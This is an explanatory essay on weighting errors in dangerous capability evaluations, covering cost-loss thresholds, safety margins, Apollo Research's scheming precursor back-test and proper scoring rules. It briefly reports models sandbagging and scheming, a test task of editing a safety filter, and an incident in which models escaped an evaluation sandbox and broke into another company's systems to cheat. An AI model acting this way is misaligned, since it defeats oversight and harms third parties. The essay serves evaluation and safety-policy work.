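# Weighting prediction errors in AI risk evaluations by their importance to harm

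## What does a dangerous capability evaluation predict, and how can the prediction be wrong?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause severe harm. These tests usually cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and AI systems that act on their own in ways their developers did not intend. Developers run them before releasing a model, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute run their own. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes how the results inform decisions. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have each published a safety framework with capability thresholds, which are levels of capability that call for stronger safeguards. Developers use the evaluations to determine whether a model has reached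 a threshold.

A dangerous capability score matters because it predicts how much harm people (or the model itself) could do once the model is in use. Evaluators get some of these predictions wrong, by different amounts and in different directions for different capabilities. Some of these errors would change the expected harm a great deal, and others hardly at all. An importance weight is a number for how much an error about one capability, test item or step should count. Whether such weights make sense depends first on exactly what an evaluation predicts.

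### From a score to expected harm

An evaluator makes three inferences to get from a test score to a statement about harm. The first is from the score to a capability, the second is from the capability to uplift (the increase in risk that AI help brings over a baseline without it), and the third is from uplift to expected harm.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out one such argument for hacking. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. This one starts from a scenario with an attacker, a kind of harm and a target. With the model's help, for instance, a technical non-expert might perform as well as a cybersecurity apprentice at finding weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The developer then chooses proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins for the dangerous work, and tests the model on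 them. In this case the tasks are "capture the flag" exercises, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a practice system. To conclude from a poor score that there is no unacceptable risk, the developer has to assume that the exercises represent real attacks, that the testers brought out what the model can do, and that the list of scenarios leaves out nothing worse.

Evaluators have to infer a model's capability from its test score. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence (having a capability) from performance (showing it), and a test measures only performance. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that if a model answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions correctly, evaluators can expect about 60% on further questions from the same set. Real tasks, however,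 do not come from that set. Developers still need a number, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's practice of mapping each capability threshold to a measurable score, which amounts to forecasting that misuse becomes plausible at about that score.

Uplift depends on who is using the model and what that person could already do. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the common meaning of uplift as a change in human capability or performance attributable to AI access, but avoids using the word as a main label because it implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* explains that the same model may supply the last thing a well-equipped laboratory needs and still leave a novice far from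 succeeding. It also describes two studies. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, a wet-lab trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on completing the multistage work. Both results can be right, but a reader who had only the first would probably have expected a larger effect in the second.

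Evaluators know least about how to estimate expected harm. The Frontier Model Forum suggests combining uplift data with the number of potential actors, how likely they are to pursue harm, and their chance of success in real conditions. It acknowledges that there is no consensus on the method. Goemans and colleagues set a qualitative threshold for acceptable risk because they think nobody can yet reliably evaluate a quantitative one.

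Three inferences may each be sound and still not justify the conclusion drawn from all of them together. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) argues that justifying each of two inferences separately does not justify combining them. The conclusion of the first study has to match the starting point of the second in object, population, conditions, outcome and period, or separate evidence has to connect the two. The protocol study and the wet-lab trial do not match in outcome, because a written plan is different from finished laboratory work. In Reynolds's own example, vendors advertised legal research tools as free of fabricated answers because of how they had built them, but a preregistered evaluation later found fabrications on more than 17% of queries.

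### An abstract pathway with three steps

Suppose a threat pathway, the sequence of steps an actor would take to cause a given harm, has three steps, A, B and C, which must all succeed. The later arguments refer to this example, whose figures are fictional.

| | Chance of success without AI help | Chance of success with AI help | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step A | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.1 |
| Step B | 0.20 | 0.60 | 3.0 |
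| Step C | 0.15 | 0.20 | 1.3 |
| Whole pathway | 0.024 | 0.108 | 4.5 |

The bottom row is the product of the rows above it: 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.024 without the model and 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.108 with it. So the uplift is 0.084 as a difference, or a factor of 4.5. Over a thousand attempts, the model would add 84 successes, and multiplying those by the harm per success gives the added expected harm. Most of the uplift comes through B. But C is still the bottleneck with or without the model, because its low chance of success limits the whole pathway.

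This simple product rests on several assumptions:

- There is no alternative route around any step.
- Each step's chance of success is the same however the actor came through the earlier ones, so that the three figures multiply.
- The actor is the same kind of person in both columns and tries each step once.
- AI help does not change how many people make the attempt, how much harm a success does, or how defenders respond.
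- The probabilities are known exactly.

All of these assumptions would fail to some degree in practice, and some failures matter more than others. If the actor can try C three times, with each try independent of the last, the pathway succeeds with probability 0.264 with AI help and 0.062 without. The ratio falls only slightly, from 4.5 to 4.3, but the absolute uplift more than doubles, to about 0.20.

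### Direction and size

An evaluation can miss a dangerous capability that the model has, or raise a false alarm by reporting one that it lacks. Suppose evaluators conclude that the model gives no help with B and enter 0.2 instead of 0.6. Their estimate for the pathway falls from 0.108 to 0.036, which leaves out six-sevenths of the uplift. If they instead overrate the model on C and enter 0.5, the estimate rises to 0.27, and they call for safeguards against a mostly nonexistent danger.

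Errors of the same size on a test's own scale can differ in size on the scale of harm. Understating A by 0.1 lowers the pathway estimate by 0.012, while understating C by 0.1 lowers it by 0.054. An error's importance also depends on how far the estimate is from a threshold. If the developer has promised safeguards at a pathway probability of 0.1, reading B as 0.55 lowers the estimate to 0.099 and removes the requirement for safeguards. If the threshold were 0.5, no error about B could change the decision, since even certain success at B would give only 0.18. The Frontier Model Forum similarly holds that a modest rise in test scores need not trigger deeper testing when the model is so far from a threshold that even a large measurement error would not bring it close.

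In *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) give a formula for the size of an evaluation's error. They rank tests on one scale by the severity of the danger each can detect, and their estimate is the highest level at which any test succeeds. They assume that no test above the AI model's true level can succeed, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. If the sensitivity of the tests, r, is constant, the chance that the estimate is more than a distance d below the truth is exp(−rd), and the average shortfall is roughly 1/r. With r = 2, for example, a model half a unit past a threshold goes undetected 37% of the time, and a model one full unit past it goes undetected 14% of the time.

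This helps explain why evaluators speak of lower bounds, but it cannot account for false alarms, and a single scale of severity cannot represent a danger that depends on A, B and C together. False alarms can happen when the test questions were in the model's training data, or when a proxy is much easier than the real task. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a rigorous uplift study removes obstacles a real attacker would face, because it gives participants a laboratory, materials and a clear goal.

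### Where the errors come from

Sampling noise is the most familiar source of error. A test has a finite number of questions, runs or participants, so its result varies by chance. In the example, the standard formula shows that a randomised trial of step B, comparing 0.6 with 0.2, would need about 20 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A trial of step C, comparing 0.20 with 0.15, would need about 900 in each group. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists human studies with 8, 57 and 100 participants. Studies of that size would detect an effect like B's fairly often and an effect like C's almost never, so "no significant uplift" is a weak basis for entering an effect of zero. Repeating the test reduces sampling noise but not the other errors.

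Under-elicitation means measuring less than a model can do because the tester did not draw out its full ability. Barnett and Thiergart describe a case from 2024. On CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of one class of vulnerability. With better scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when given several attempts. Repeating the original test would have made the 5% estimate more precise without correcting this error. Safety training can also hide ability, because a refusal looks like a failure, and a model may underperform on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging.

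How much elicitation is enough depends on the threat. For misuse, testers have to draw more capability out of the model than the attackers they have in mind could, and they can give themselves advantages such as a version of the model without safety training. The standard inability argument in *Safety Cases* (2024) therefore requires that the model fail the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning (further training) aimed at passing them. For a model acting on its own, there is no human attacker to compare against, so testers would have to get close to the limit of what the model can do, and nobody has a method for showing that they have. Elicitation results also go out of date, since users may find better prompts and tools months after release.

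A proxy task may also fail to match the real one. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) state that failure on a proxy can support a claim of safety only if anything that can do the dangerous task can also pass the proxy. This assumption is false if there is even one unforeseen way to do the dangerous task without the tested skill. They think evaluators might justify the assumption for human misuse, given enough expertise about the threat, but see no clear way to justify it for autonomous systems, which may succeed by methods no human would use.

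A model that passes a necessary proxy has met one requirement for harm but may not meet the others, so evaluators who choose proxies for their necessity should expect some false alarms. Failing a necessary proxy also does not rule out uplift. In the example, step B is necessary for harm, but AI help with B is not, because one actor in five manages it unaided. A model that fails every test related to B still raises the chance of completing the pathway from 0.024 to 0.036 by helping with A and C. For an expert who already succeeds at B nine times in ten, the test of B has almost no bearing on the risk.

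Some proposals set a looser, statistical standard. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) would have researchers measure how similar tasks are and show that a proxy predicts performance on nearby tasks, for example with an out-of-sample R² above 0.25, before they extend the finding to more distant ones. An R² of 0.25 leaves three-quarters of the variation unexplained. That may be enough to forecast an average, but it is far from showing that success on the proxy is necessary for danger, so it could not support a claim that failure rules danger out. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that changing the response format moved measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points, and that results in one format could not predict the size of the change. Those were tests of safe behaviour, and the direction of the gap was different for capability. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that a benchmark can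 return the same score every time and still systematically leave out part of what it is meant to measure.

An evaluation can also miss a danger because nobody tested the relevant capability. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and classed 170 of them (81%) as testing only risks that people already know and understand. Two looked for wholly unforeseen behaviour. Experts may also pick the wrong bottleneck, so that a model fails the chosen test but contributes to harm in another way. Testing models one at a time overlooks an attacker who uses one model for ideas and another for implementation. A threat model that assumes a malicious user also misses harm that models cause without one. CSIS recounts a July 2026 incident, disclosed by OpenAI, in which models undergoing an internal hacking evaluation got out of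 their isolated environment and broke into systems at another company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation.

Unlike the other errors, an untested capability has no score to correct. By leaving it out, the evaluator has in effect given it a weight of zero.

### Extrapolating to later models

Besides evaluating the model under test, developers want to know whether the next one will be dangerous. To predict this, they look for precursor capabilities, which *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) defines as smaller preliminary components that a model needs before it can have a high-impact capability. Developers plan to test for these at intervals. As long as the precursors are absent, they treat the next stretch of scaling (training with more computing power or better methods) as safe.

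The two papers by Barnett and Thiergart describe several ways this plan can fail even when the developer follows it. The gap between precursor and danger may be smaller than expected, so that a model acquires both between two scheduled evaluations. The supposed precursor may not be necessary, so the dangerous capability can appear without it. Or the two may appear together because a third factor produces both. A developer who tracks only training compute can also be surprised by a better algorithm or a new elicitation method, which may raise both the precursor and the dangerous capability without more compute. Precursor tests also have all the problems of ordinary tests, including under-elicitation. In the example, an evaluator who treated performance on A as the early sign for B would have seen A rise from 0.8 to 0.9 while B tripled.

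Shah and colleagues assume approximate continuity, meaning that general capabilities will not make large jumps if inputs such as compute and research effort increase fairly gradually. This assumption is reasonable, and it makes advance testing worth doing. But a particular skill can improve faster than general capability does. Small improvements also multiply across the steps of a pathway. If three necessary steps each become a fifth more likely to succeed, the whole pathway becomes 73% more likely to succeed. There is little empirical evidence so far, but Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) reports a discouraging result from the evaluator's check of its own precursor tests.

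### Weighting items, forecasts and effort

Weighting errors by importance can mean three different operations, which are easy to confuse because all three are called "weighting".

One approach is to weight test items within a total score. Suppose the values in the with-AI column of the example, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, are a model's scores on three tests. Their average is 0.57. A second model scoring 0.6, 0.55 and 0.55 has the same unweighted average, but its pathway succeeds with probability 0.18, compared with 0.108 for the first model. Benchmarks rarely go beyond an unweighted total. Of the 210 benchmarks in the review by Yu and colleagues, 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled justification for the levels.

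Weights can also apply to errors in forecasts. A forecaster gives a probability that a model has some capability, or that an actor will succeed at a step. When evidence comes in later, a grader assigns a penalty that grows with the gap between the forecast and what the evidence shows. A weight multiplies that penalty, so an error about C could carry a larger penalty than an equal error about A. Unlike test items, forecasters can see the grading rule and change what they report in response.

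The remaining use of the weights is to help divide testing effort before there are any results to grade. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) notes that most threat models involve several capabilities or several paths to harm, and recommends prioritizing capabilities that are bottlenecks for attackers, address the hardest parts of the work, or allow an attack to grow in scale. The choice of what to test next depends on both how much harm an error would cause and how much another test would reduce the chance of making it. An evaluator might give errors about C the largest weight when grading forecasts and still spend the next month testing B, because 40 participants could be enough to settle the question for B, while 1,800 would barely be enough for C.

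## Should missing a dangerous capability count for more than a false alarm?

Missing a dangerous capability should usually count for more than a false alarm, because the harm from a miss is usually larger than the burden of an unnecessary precaution. How much more depends on the size of each, and on whether the error changes what the developer does. Weather forecasters worked out the basic rule decades ago for people deciding whether to pay for protection against a possible storm.

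### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a developer can take a precaution, such as stronger safeguards, at a cost C, which it pays whether or not the AI model is dangerous. If the model is dangerous, the loss is L without the precaution and zero with it. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on weather forecasting, traces this decision model to work by Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977.

| | Model is dangerous | Model is not dangerous |
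|---|---|---|
| Precaution | C | C |
| No precaution | L | 0 |

*Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs, 2015) derives the rule by comparing the average expense of taking the precaution with that of going without it. Taking it always has an expense of C, while going without has an average expense of pL, where p is the probability of danger. Taking the precaution is therefore less expensive on average whenever p is above C/L, which is the decision threshold. With C = 1 and L = 20, the threshold is 5%.

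This rule already makes a miss count for more than a false alarm. Compared with the right choice, a false alarm loses 1 and a miss loses 19 (the loss of 20, minus the 1 that the precaution would have used up). The threshold is therefore 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. A developer who thought the two mistakes equally bad would take the precaution only when danger was more likely than not.

The same costs can be used to grade a test over many models. A formula from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, adds C for every hit or false alarm and L for every miss, then divides by the number of forecasts. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models are dangerous. Test X finds 40 of them and raises 100 false alarms, while test Y finds 48 and raises 200. Y is the better test because its total expense is 288, against 340 for X, although counting all errors equally would favour X, which makes 110 errors against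 Y's 202. Without any test, the developer's expense would be 1,000 whether it protected every model or none.

Nobody has reliable figures for C or L for AI models, and the threshold depends heavily on them. If L is 1,000 rather than 20, the threshold falls to 0.1%, and a study with a few dozen participants is too small to distinguish a probability of 0.1% from one of 1%. The developer would then take the precaution almost regardless of the test result.

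Each precaution also has its own threshold. If extra monitoring caused a loss of 0.2 and would prevent a loss of 20, it would be worthwhile when the chance of the larger loss was above 1%. A delay that caused a loss of 5 to prevent the same loss would be worthwhile only above 25%. This is a reason to start less burdensome safeguards early, on evidence that would not justify delaying a model.

Thresholds also differ between decision makers. *GenCast* uses the cost-loss model to value one forecast for many users, some of whom act on a small probability of severe weather while others wait until they are confident. In the example, a developer that bears the whole cost of the precaution but only a tenth of the harm faces a loss of 2 instead of 20. Its threshold is therefore 50%, ten times society's. This is a reason to give outsiders a say in setting the threshold.

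### When an error changes the decision

Under the cost-loss rule, an error matters only if it moves the estimate across the threshold. Suppose the true probability of danger is 30% and evaluators estimate 60%. Both figures are above the 5% threshold, so the developer takes the same precaution either way. If the true probability is instead 8% and evaluators estimate 2%, the developer skips the precaution and faces an expected loss of 1.6, when the precaution would have cost 1. This error leaves the developer 0.6 worse off in expectation, although it is only 6 percentage points, compared with 30 in the first case.

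The opposite error costs the same amount. If the true probability is 2% and the reading is 8%, the developer spends 1 to avoid an expected loss of 0.4, which wastes 0.6. In general, an error that crosses the threshold costs L times the distance between the true probability and the threshold, so overestimates and underestimates cost the same when the true probabilities are equally far from 5%. Misses are worse overall because the true probability can be much further above 5% than below it. The maximum cost is 19 for a miss, when danger is certain, and 1 for a false alarm, when there is no danger.

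So a developer can easily count its caution twice. The 5% threshold already includes the fact that misses are expensive. If evaluators also triple every probability to be safe, the developer will in effect act at 1.7%, and will pay for precautions that its own figures for C and L do not justify. Evaluators who give probabilities should give their honest ones and leave the caution to the threshold. (Whether a grading rule can reward them for doing so is a separate problem.)

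Correcting a known bias is different from adding caution. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues point out that the simple rule assumes that forecasts are reliable. When they aren't, the user should act at or above the forecast for which the event actually happens with frequency C/L. Under-elicitation tends to make evaluators' estimates too low. If models rated at 2% were dangerous 5% of the time, a developer whose C/L is 5% should act at a rating of 2%. Weather services can calculate such corrections from thousands of past forecasts. AI developers have no comparable record for severe harm, so they have to estimate the bias from isolated cases such as GPT-4 Turbo's results on CyberSecEval 2.

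### Why the best estimate can be the 90th percentile

Precautions can also vary in strength. A developer may want a single estimate of how dangerous a model is so that it can choose safeguards to match. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues extend the cost-loss model to this case, with C as the cost of each unit of protection and L as the loss from each unit of harm left unprotected. Each unit of excess protection wastes C, while each missing unit loses L but saves C, for a net loss of L − C. If L is ten times C, an underestimate is therefore nine times as bad per unit as an overestimate.

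The best estimate in this case is the 90th percentile of what the evaluator thinks the truth might be. Raising the estimate slightly wastes one unit if the truth is below it and saves nine if the truth is above it. If F is the probability that the truth is below the estimate, raising it is worthwhile as long as 9(1 − F) is greater than F, so the evaluator should stop when F reaches 0.9. For other values of C and L, the best estimate is the percentile 1 − C/L. This is an old result in statistics, for which Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, cites textbooks from 1961 and 1967.

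Suppose evaluators think the chance of success at step B of the abstract pathway, with AI help, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8. Their middle estimate is 0.6, and the 90th percentile is 0.76. With steps A and C unchanged, using 0.76 raises the pathway estimate from 0.108 to 0.137. If underestimating B is given nine times the weight of overestimating it by the same amount, using 0.76 instead of 0.6 reduces the expected weighted error by 64%. If a larger trial then narrowed the range to between 0.55 and 0.65, the 90th percentile would be 0.64 and the pathway estimate would be 0.115.

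This gives a formal reason for a safety margin, which is a deliberate gap between the best guess and the figure a developer acts on. It also determines how large the margin should be. Greater uncertainty calls for a larger margin, so a developer can reduce the margin by gathering better evidence. A fixed rule such as "add 20%" doesn't adjust for uncertainty.

Using the 90th percentile assumes that the penalty for an error rises in proportion to its size. If the penalty rises with the square of the error instead, and underestimates are still penalized nine times as heavily, Gneiting's formulas give a lower answer, which for step B is 0.70, three-quarters of the way up the range. Setting the margin therefore requires knowing how harm grows with the size of a miss, as well as how much worse misses are than false alarms.

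Evaluators therefore need to know what kind of estimate the developer wants. Gneiting shows why in a simulation of a volatile asset price. One forecaster, the statistician, knows how the price is generated and reports the mean, while another, the pessimist, always forecasts 0.05. The pessimist has the lower average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, because the best forecast under that measure is the median, which is well below the mean here. Two evaluators with identical beliefs could likewise report 0.6 and 0.76 for step B if a developer asked each only for a "best estimate". Developers can avoid this by asking for a named percentile, or for the whole range with probabilities attached.

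A developer should also apply the margin only once, to the final result. Suppose evaluators use the 90th percentile for each of three steps and then multiply the three estimates. If the uncertainties are independent, equally large and roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the product is at nearly the 99th percentile for the whole pathway. A developer who chose the 90th percentile because it considers underestimates nine times as bad as overestimates would then be treating them as about 75 times as bad.

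### Apollo's back-test

The formulas above assume that a test provides some information about the danger. In July 2025, Apollo Research checked this for its own precursor tests. It had built them in May 2024 to give early warning of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that conflict with those of its developers or users. In December 2024 it released tests that measured scheming more directly, so it could compare the two sets of results to see whether the earlier tests would have given warning of the later scores.

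The precursor tests covered self-reasoning and theory of mind (keeping track of what someone else knows). In one self-reasoning task, a model had to write an email containing a word that a safety filter blocked, which required noticing the block and removing the word from the filter's list. In one theory-of-mind task, a model had to order items for a baby's gender-reveal party without letting the parent find out the gender. In the scheming tests, a model had a goal and discovered that its developers or users wanted something else. Every task had easy, medium and hard versions, with fewer hints at each harder level.

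Apollo gave 22 models simple tools and ran each evaluation 100 times per model. At each level of difficulty, it then paired a warning threshold on the precursor tests with a danger threshold on the scheming tests, using a 10 × 10 grid of values. A miss was a model that scored below the warning threshold but above the danger threshold. A false alarm was a model that scored above the warning threshold but below the danger threshold. Apollo wanted to be able to make claims such as that no model scores below 0.3 on the precursor tests but above 0.1 on the scheming tests.

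Some pairs of warning and danger thresholds had low miss rates, but often only because few models can count as misses when the danger threshold is as high as 0.85. Misses were common at many of the pairs that would have been useful, where the warning threshold was at or above the danger threshold. Apollo also plotted false alarms, which it considered less critical than misses. It judged the error rates unacceptable for high-risk uses.

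The other checks were also discouraging. Precursor scores explained little of the variation in scheming scores. The easy precursor tests had some predictive value, but the hard ones were uninformative or misleading. If precursor abilities develop before scheming, models should score higher on the precursor tests than on the scheming tests. They mostly did on the easy and medium versions, but not on the hard ones. Apollo thinks its hard tasks were badly designed because many depended on a single unexpected insight. In the email task without hints, for example, the model has to suspect that something is altering its output, and even very capable models often scored zero.

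Weighting errors differently cannot fix a test like this. A developer that worries more about misses can lower the warning threshold, which reduces misses but adds false alarms. But when capable and incapable models both score zero, no threshold can separate them. The developer can then only compare the prior probability of danger with C/L, and would do better to work on a different test.

Apollo describes the work as a research note, less rigorous than a paper, and warns against drawing broad conclusions from a small set of tests. The scheming tests partly measure whether a model is inclined to scheme, as well as whether it can, which may explain some of the weak prediction. Precursor scores correlated with general capability at 0.82, while scheming scores correlated with it at 0.41, which was not statistically significant. On the other hand, Apollo chose its comparisons with hindsight,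 so real forecasts would probably have done worse.

The small number of models also makes the miss rate uncertain. Suppose ten of the 22 were above the danger threshold and a warning threshold caught them all. Even if the ten were independent, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. Choosing the best of 100 pairs of thresholds also makes that pair look better than it would on new models. Apollo mainly recommends measuring the dangerous capability directly wherever possible. That seems right for scheming, but evaluators cannot safely do this for every kind of weapon.

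### Safety margins in practice

Developers and regulators already treat misses as worse than false alarms, mostly without giving a ratio. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) describe the most statistical version of this approach in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. A developer can check whether either the average measured uplift or the upper end of its confidence interval is below a threshold. They recommend a larger sample if the interval overlaps the threshold.

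The choice between the average and the upper end makes a large difference in small studies. In a trial of step C with 20 people in each group, success rates of 20% with AI help and 15% without would give an uplift of 5 percentage points, far from statistical significance. The upper end of the usual 95% interval would be about 28 points, so the trial would not rule out a large uplift. With 900 people in each group and the same success rates, the upper end would be about 8.5 points.

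The upper end of a 95% interval can be read loosely as the 97.5th percentile, which would be the best estimate if underestimates were 39 times as bad as overestimates. The upper end of an 80% interval would match the nine-to-one case. These intervals cover only sampling noise, so developers have to use judgement to set a further allowance for under-elicitation and poor proxies.

Raman and colleagues also want the thresholds to be conservative. For models whose weights anyone can download, they suggest setting the threshold at, for example, halfway to the level of a human expert, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot withdraw the model. A developer can combine this threshold with the upper end of an interval without counting the same caution twice, since the interval allows for noise in the measurement and the lower threshold allows for the failure of safeguards.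 The developer should still be able to say which uncertainty each margin is for.

Anthropic guards against missing a dangerous capability by requiring evidence that a model does not need stronger protections. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that, under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, these protections apply when a model reaches a capability threshold, and also when the company has not yet determined that the model is "sufficiently far below" it. The second condition applied to Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. Anthropic activated the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which are meant to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers, although it had not established that the model needed them. The previous standard had relied on training models to refuse dangerous requests, and on security against opportunistic theft of the model's weights.

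Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that the company's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require ASL-3, but that the company had already started implementing the standard because it expected that later models might need it. In cost-loss terms, this lowers C, since safeguards that are ready in time do not delay a release. How far below a threshold counts as "sufficiently far" remains open, and Anthropic decides it case by case.

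OpenAI has also acted before it was sure. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026), it treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity as a precaution, the first time it had launched a model at that level. In August 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra would reach the next level, Critical, and that it had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. On 1 September, OpenAI rated the model Critical. That rating was consistent with the precaution, but one case is poor evidence about the policy. A developer that takes precautions at a 5% probability of danger should expect most of them to turn out unnecessary, and one confirmed danger or false alarm would not show that its threshold was wrong.

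"Cannot rule out" is also a weak standard unless the developer states in advance how small the probability has to be, or what test result would count as ruling the capability out. Evaluators can hardly ever rule out a capability completely, so taken literally the standard would always justify every precaution.

The safety and security chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the European Commission released in July 2025, asks developers for an explicit safety margin. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, developers must assess each systemic risk against preset tiers before release and adjust for the effect of their safeguards. They must then quantify a margin that accounts for gaps or limitations in their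 evaluations and for the chance that someone gets around the safeguards.

This margin covers more than Anthropic's does, because it applies to the risk that remains after safeguards and not only to the model's capability. The developer has to work out how large the margin should be, and could use the percentile result to do so. It would state how many times worse an underestimate is than an overestimate and how uncertain its estimate is, then calculate the margin from the two. Regulators could then dispute the ratio, which is a value judgement, separately from the evidence.

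### What false alarms cost

The harm a false alarm does depends on the setting. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, calls a false positive "operational friction" and a false negative a "systemic catastrophe". This view is reasonable for the AI systems Radpour discusses, which warn laboratory staff about hazards. If a person notices 80% of hazards and an AI system independently notices 70%, the two together miss only 6%, and an unnecessary warning takes a moment's attention. A false alarm about a model's capabilities can delay a release or remove functions that many people would have used, so the laboratory weighting cannot simply be carried over to capability evaluations.

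The most obvious loss comes from delay, because nobody gets a model's benefits while its developer holds it back. These benefits could be large for a model that helps with medical research or education, and losing them counts toward C along with the price of the safeguards. The loss also depends on how long the precaution lasts. A developer that restricts a model for a month while it runs a larger trial loses much less than one that restricts it indefinitely, so weaker evidence can justify the shorter restriction.

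Safeguards may also block people who would use the model for defence. The skills that help an attacker find a flaw in software also help its owner find and fix it, so restricting the model may cause harm by leaving more flaws unfixed. The cost-loss rule can include this harm. Suppose the precaution costs 1, blocks defensive work worth another 1, and prevents only half of the loss of 20. The threshold is then 2/10, or 20%, four times the original figure. Developers can reduce this harm by giving vetted defenders wider access than the public, as OpenAI has planned to do for Astra's cyber capabilities.

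The damage that false alarms do to credibility is harder to measure. Roulston and Smith, in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the cost-loss model to Aesop's fable. They value the work villagers lose by responding at $60 and the threatened sheep at $600, so the boy should raise the alarm whenever the probability of a wolf is above 10%. Up to 90% of his alarms could then be false even though his policy was right, but the villagers in the fable stopped responding after two or three false alarms.

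Roulston and Smith then assume that people comply less often when the warning threshold is low, because they have seen more false alarms. In their simplest version, the share who comply equals the threshold, and forecasts of every probability are equally common. When protection costs very little compared with the loss, the best threshold for issuing a warning rises to about 58%. It is also about 58%, instead of 5%, in the example with C = 1 and L = 20. They note that the United Kingdom's severe weather service used a threshold of 60% for its early warnings, which would look far too high if everyone complied.

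That result should not lead developers to wait for a 58% chance of catastrophe. Roulston and Smith say that the relation between false alarms and compliance is poorly understood. When they model rare events and an audience with little tolerance for false alarms, raising the threshold reduces the average expense by less than 5%, because that audience responds only to near-certain warnings, which are rare. The argument also applies only when the precaution depends on other people acting on the warning. A developer that adds safeguards to its own model does not need the public to believe a warning, so its threshold stays at C/L. A government agency that urges companies to hold back their models has to consider whether they will listen next time. It may keep more of its credibility if it publishes the probability with the warning, so that a precaution taken at 8% does not look like a mistaken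 prediction when no harm follows.

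## Can a forecaster's errors be weighted by harm without rewarding exaggeration?

A regulator can weight errors about dangerous capabilities more heavily and still reward honest forecasts, as long as the weights do not depend on the outcome. If it multiplies the penalty only when a danger proves real, forecasters do best by reporting higher probabilities than they believe.

### Prediction evaluations

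Before a regulator can weight errors, it needs forecasts and results to compare. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Chan proposes getting both from prediction evaluations, in which a developer sees the results of one set of tests and predicts the results of another set that it has not run. A developer that can't do this probably also can't predict how the model will behave in use, where conditions vary much more.

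Chan's main example is a hypothetical licensing system. A developer submits a model along with its test results, and the regulator builds new tests of the same kind with a wider variety of inputs. The regulator describes these tests in detail but puts the developer in a monitored environment where it cannot run them. The developer predicts, yes or no, whether the model will succeed on each test, and the regulator compares these predictions with the results. If the predictions are poor, the regulator could ask for more tests, require closer monitoring, or block the release until the predictions improve.

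Chan treats accuracy close to 50% as a sign of poor understanding. That works only if the model passes about half the tests. If it fails 95% of them, a developer that always predicts failure will be right 95% of the time. Chan also suggests a better comparison, with a control group that knows only basic facts such as the model's size and training compute. He acknowledges that a regulator might learn more by running more tests, and that developers may not differ enough in accuracy for the comparison to be useful.

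Chan also warns that penalising underestimates more heavily than overestimates may give developers a strong incentive to overestimate. Suppose a developer must predict whether its model will succeed on a test, and the penalty is 10 for a wrong "no" and 1 for a wrong "yes". If the developer thinks the model will succeed with probability p, its expected penalty is 10p for answering no and 1 − p for answering yes. It should therefore answer yes whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9%, even when it thinks the model will probably fail.

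### Scores that reward honest probabilities

The regulator would learn more by asking for probabilities, but it would then need a penalty that gives forecasters no reason to misreport them. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe. The rule is strictly proper if every other report gives a higher expected penalty.

The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome coded as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who reports q pays (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² otherwise. If the forecaster believes the probability is p, the expected penalty is

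p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

A forecaster who believes the probability is p but reports q has an expected penalty of p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The forecaster cannot change the first term, and the second is zero only when q equals p. At p = 5%, the honest report has an expected penalty of 0.0475, and reporting about 34% raises it to about 0.134.

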